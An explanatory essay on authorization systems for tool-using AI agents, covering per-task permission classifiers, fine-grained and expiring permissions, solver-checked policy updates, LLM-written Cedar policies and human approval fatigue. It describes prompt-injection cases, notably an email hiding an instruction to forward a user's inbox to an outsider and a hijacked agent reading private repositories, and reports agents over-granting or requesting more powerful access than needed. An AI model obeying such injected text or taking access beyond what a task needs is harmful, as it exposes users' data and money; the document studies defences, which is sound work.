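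Suppose the research agent runs 50 experiments a month. Forty-nine fit on a g-small, and one uses a dataset that needs the memory of a g-medium.

| Limit | The rare experiment | The other 49 |
|---|---|---|
| g-small only | Fails | Get what they need |
| g-small and g-medium at all times | Succeeds | Could also use a g-medium |
| g-small, plus a g-medium for the rare experiment | Succeeds if someone recognises the need | Get what they need |

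The limit fitted to the average job works 98% of the time, but the experiment it blocks may be the most important one of the month. If a g-medium costs $60 an hour and a billing alert stops spending 12 hours late, the looser limit raises the worst-case bill for four machines from $1,940 to $3,380, a risk the laboratory would accept all month to allow one experiment.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should judge authorization systems by wrongful refusals and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. It adds that the field has no agreed criteria for doing so.

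### Predicting what each task needs

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) built a dataset for measuring both errors. It contains 600 tasks for agents at a fictional software company with six departments. It also lists 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. A language model wrote the tasks without seeing the permissions. In a separate step, a model labelled each task with the permissions it needed, typically two to four.

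A human reviewer then independently labelled what 60 of the tasks needed and disagreed with the model on 20 of 688 decisions. On a second look, the reviewer attributed ten of these disagreements to human error and eight to model error, and judged two ambiguous.

Noyan used the company's written policy to set a ceiling for each department, meaning the most permissions an agent working for it could ever have. In 46 cases, a task needed a permission that its department lacked, and all of these tasks were plausible work. For example, analysts needed to fetch live data from the internet. Noyan widened some ceilings and changed the policy to route other work differently, then regenerated the tasks and found only three such cases. The new tasks came from the revised policy, so the improvement may not carry over to a real company. But someone writing a limit from job descriptions can easily miss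 ordinary work, as the original 46 cases show.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), Noyan tested whether software could set a tighter limit for each task. Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the tasks to predict the necessary permissions from the task description, then tested it on the other 100. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by its risk, for a total of 31 across all 15 permissions.

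| What limits the agent | Share of weighted permissions removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

Limits for each task are much tighter, but they also block much more work. The share of permissions removed is misleading by itself because it counts wrongful refusals as improvements. A system that granted nothing would score 100%, and adding the ceiling to the classifier raised the share by 0.2 points only by removing permissions that two tasks needed.

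The classifier grants a permission when its confidence passes a threshold, so an administrator can adjust the threshold to reduce one kind of error while allowing more of the other. Noyan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, with six examples in its instructions.

| Model and setting | Average weight of unneeded permissions granted | Tasks that got everything they needed |
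|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, strictest | 0.42 | 73% |
| RoBERTa-large, recommended | 0.53 | 79% |
| RoBERTa-large, loosest | 0.97 | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strictest | 0.67 | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, recommended | 0.91 | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 2.88 | 90% |

With Haiku, raising the share of tasks with every needed permission from 86% to 90% more than tripled the unneeded permissions. No setting met both of the conditions for practical use that Noyan had set before the experiments: fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission, and precision (the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, averaged over the 15 types) had to reach 90%.

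These results come from only 100 invented tasks, none of them malicious, in the same six departments that the classifier was trained on. None of the 15 permissions covers renting machines or making payments, so the results are only indirect evidence about resource acquisition. *SkillScope* (2026) reports better accuracy on a related problem, judging whether an action exceeds what a task needs. It found 93.1% of the excessive actions, and 93.5% of the actions it flagged were excessive.

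### Permissions that are too coarse

Noyan found that a better classifier might not help much, because some permissions cover both safe and dangerous actions. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the remaining unneeded risk, and it covers public figures and customer records alike.

Coarse permissions can also cause rules against dangerous combinations to block tasks that don't need both permissions. One of Noyan's rules takes away internet access from any agent that can read uploaded files, since the agent could leak them. When Noyan applied the rule to department ceilings without the classifier, it blocked 28 of the data department's 90 tasks. All 28 needed the internet, but none needed an uploaded file. Blocking the agent only when it tries to use both permissions should avoid this, though Noyan hasn't tested it.

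*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system with finer permissions. An application arranges its resources in a tree, such as a calendar divided into years, months and days. Each permission combines part of the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026. When the agent makes a request, AC4A works out what the request needs, subtracts what the user has granted, and refuses if anything is left. On websites, AC4A enforces the same permissions by hiding the parts of the page that the agent may not use.

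In Sharma and Grossman's flight-booking demonstration, an agent with permission to read June's calendar couldn't read July's or add an event in June. It could search for flights but couldn't book one until the user gave permission for that flight, and it needed another permission to read the credit card. One booking could therefore take four permissions. They report two demonstrations and no success rates, so their results show that the checks work but not how many ordinary tasks an agent would complete under them.

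AC4A's permissions also last until someone removes them. If a user lets an agent change one calendar event, the agent could later use that permission to delete another event on the same day. Sharma and Grossman leave open which permissions are right for a task.

### When the task changes partway through

Noyan's classifier uses only the original request, but some of an agent's needs become clear only during the work. An agent investigating a fault might start by reading a report, then find that it has to inspect the code, and then have to run it. A limit based on the original request would stop the investigation, while one that allowed for every possible need would be almost as loose as the department's ceiling.

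*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a way to update the policy during a task. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. Alice asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes adding permissions to read email and post to Slack. One of those messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, and the model might propose allowing that too.

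Progent uses an SMT solver to compare each proposed policy with the current one. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked, it takes effect immediately. Otherwise it needs approval from a person or a predefined rule. On AgentDojo, the collection of simulated attacks used to test several earlier systems, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained useful.

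The solver ensures that permissions never grow without approval, but it can't check whether an approval is wise. Alice's request and the attacker's both reach the agent in an email. The research agent's claim that it needs a g-medium for a large dataset also looks the same whether or not it is true.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes giving the agent a budget for extra permissions. The agent starts with a small baseline and may request more within an outer limit that its owner sets. Every extra permission expires and uses part of the budget, which refills over time. More powerful permissions use more of it, as do repeated requests and permissions that bring the agent closer to a forbidden combination. The agent can see these amounts when it plans.

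In one illustration, an agent has to repair a program. It reads the code first, requests write access once it has found the fault, and gives up both permissions when it has finished. This uses 93 units, and the agent holds write access for six minutes. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units.

The budget also gives a bound that holds even if the agent ignores the costs:

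extra power held × time ≤ starting budget + refill rate × time elapsed + top-ups the owner approves

With a starting budget of 600 and a refill of 5 a minute, the left side can't exceed 900 over an hour unless the owner approves more. This bound assumes that the agent has no other route to the resources. The bound limits how long the agent holds power, but not what the agent does with that power. Parkinson and colleagues note that an agent can leak a secret in seconds. An agent that may launch machines for one minute can start one that runs all month, so the laboratory would still need its cap on machine-hours.

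So far this is a proposal with a simulation that uses illustrative numbers. Nobody knows whether language models would respond sensibly to the costs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

### Policies written from plain English

If the laboratory describes its limit in English and a language model turns it into a policy, the policy can be consistent but differ from what the laboratory meant. No solver can detect this error from the policy alone. Cedar Analysis can find rules that contradict each other or allow every request, because these faults are visible in the policy itself.

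Suppose the laboratory writes, "The agent may launch g-small machines, or g-medium machines with approval, on weekdays." The phrase "on weekdays" might apply to both types or only to g-medium. Both readings give a consistent policy, but the second lets the agent launch g-small machines on weekends.

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give an example. A company wants its finance managers to make payments only during business hours, and only for approved invoices unless the manager is using the company's network. A natural mistake is to write the network exception as a separate rule. Managers on the network can then pay at any hour, because the exception removes the time restriction as well as the approval requirement.

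Zhou and colleagues asked models to write Cedar policies for 375 requirements of this kind. A solver checked whether each policy allowed everything it should and nothing it shouldn't. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar 97.9% of the time, but only 33.6% of its policies passed every check. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 100% and 30.7%. Both models passed roughly 70% of the individual checks, so many of the wrong policies were partly right, but a single wrong rule may be enough to give an agent access it shouldn't have.

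These rates depend heavily on the test. In the AutoCedar experiment described earlier, a model writing policies directly got 66% of them exactly right. The checks in *RAISE* were generated automatically, so a model could also fail by reading an ambiguous sentence in a different but reasonable way.

Detailed feedback helps a good deal. Zhou and colleagues told a small model they had trained which checks its policy had failed, and gave it examples of the offending requests where available. Its success rate rose from 42.9% to 64.0%, compared with a gain of two points when they told it only that it had failed. They also raised the model's success on new combinations of one fictional organisation's rules from 7.8% to 94.9% by training it on about a thousand verified cases from that organisation. A large company might find such training worthwhile, but a laboratory with a two-rule limit would do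 better to write the limit by hand.

A policy can pass its proof and still be wrong. In the AutoCedar experiment, 197 policies passed the checks against their own ceilings and floors, but 19 of them differed from what the requirements meant. Vatsa and colleagues traced all 19 errors to the ceilings and floors. In 16 cases, a floor required access that the correct policy refused, so the solver would have rejected that policy.

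### Who should decide?

Administrators can set a fixed limit before the agent starts. The laboratory can then prove that its policies respect the limit, and nothing the agent reads can change it. A fixed limit also interrupts little work if the administrators understood the work well. Noyan's revised ceilings blocked only two of the 100 test tasks, but they removed little unneeded access. In practice, organisations tend to grant too much. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's analysis of several cloud services, in which users and programs used only 1% of their permissions.

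Noyan argues for setting limits separately for each task. Companies gave employees permissions by role because nobody had time to adjust them for every job, but an agent's task arrives as text that software can read in a fraction of a second. However, the software can misjudge the task, or an attacker can alter the description to get more access. Larger models don't necessarily solve this. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites evidence that leading models both withhold access a task needs and grant access it doesn't need.

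A person who approves requests as they arise may know things that neither a policy nor a classifier contains, such as whether this month's dataset is too large for a g-small. But people stop paying attention when they get too many requests. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) summarises field studies of browser security warnings, in which habit and fatigue led people to grant too much. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

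This approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. It would be alarming if people approved at the same rate regardless of what the agent asked for, because an agent that could ask again after a refusal would then have a 99.5% chance of approval within two attempts.

Letting a language model handle approvals removes the fatigue, but the model may still grant too much. *"Allow" to Achieve* found that agents operating phones also granted too much, even when nobody was trying to manipulate them. AC4A has a mode in which a model grants whatever permission the agent lacks, and Sharma and Grossman say this mode offers no security beyond a record of what happened.

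Asking people less often, with better information, seems more promising. In a simulation by Parkinson and colleagues, a hijacked agent that is supposed to summarise a public project's issues tries to read one private code repository after another. The owner gets one combined request covering 22 repositories, which is much easier to recognise as suspicious than 22 separate prompts. Parkinson and colleagues recommend that the explanation shown to the owner come from the system's own records, because an attacker may control the agent's account of why it needs access. Nobody has yet tested whether owners decide better this way.

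The laboratory doesn't have to choose only one of these methods. It can use a fixed ceiling as the outer limit:

effective permissions = ceiling ∩ (permissions for the task ∪ extra permissions a person approves)

The proof then needs to cover only the ceiling, and a mistake by the classifier or the person can't take the agent beyond it. The laboratory should therefore base the ceiling on how much it could tolerate losing if every other decision went wrong, and use the limits for each task to fit the average job.

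For the research agent, the ceiling might allow one g-medium at a time within the $500 budget, while ordinary tasks get only g-small. If the classifier fails to recognise the rare experiment, the work waits until someone approves the larger machine. If someone approves a g-medium for a bad reason, the agent still can't launch a g-large or spend more than the budget.
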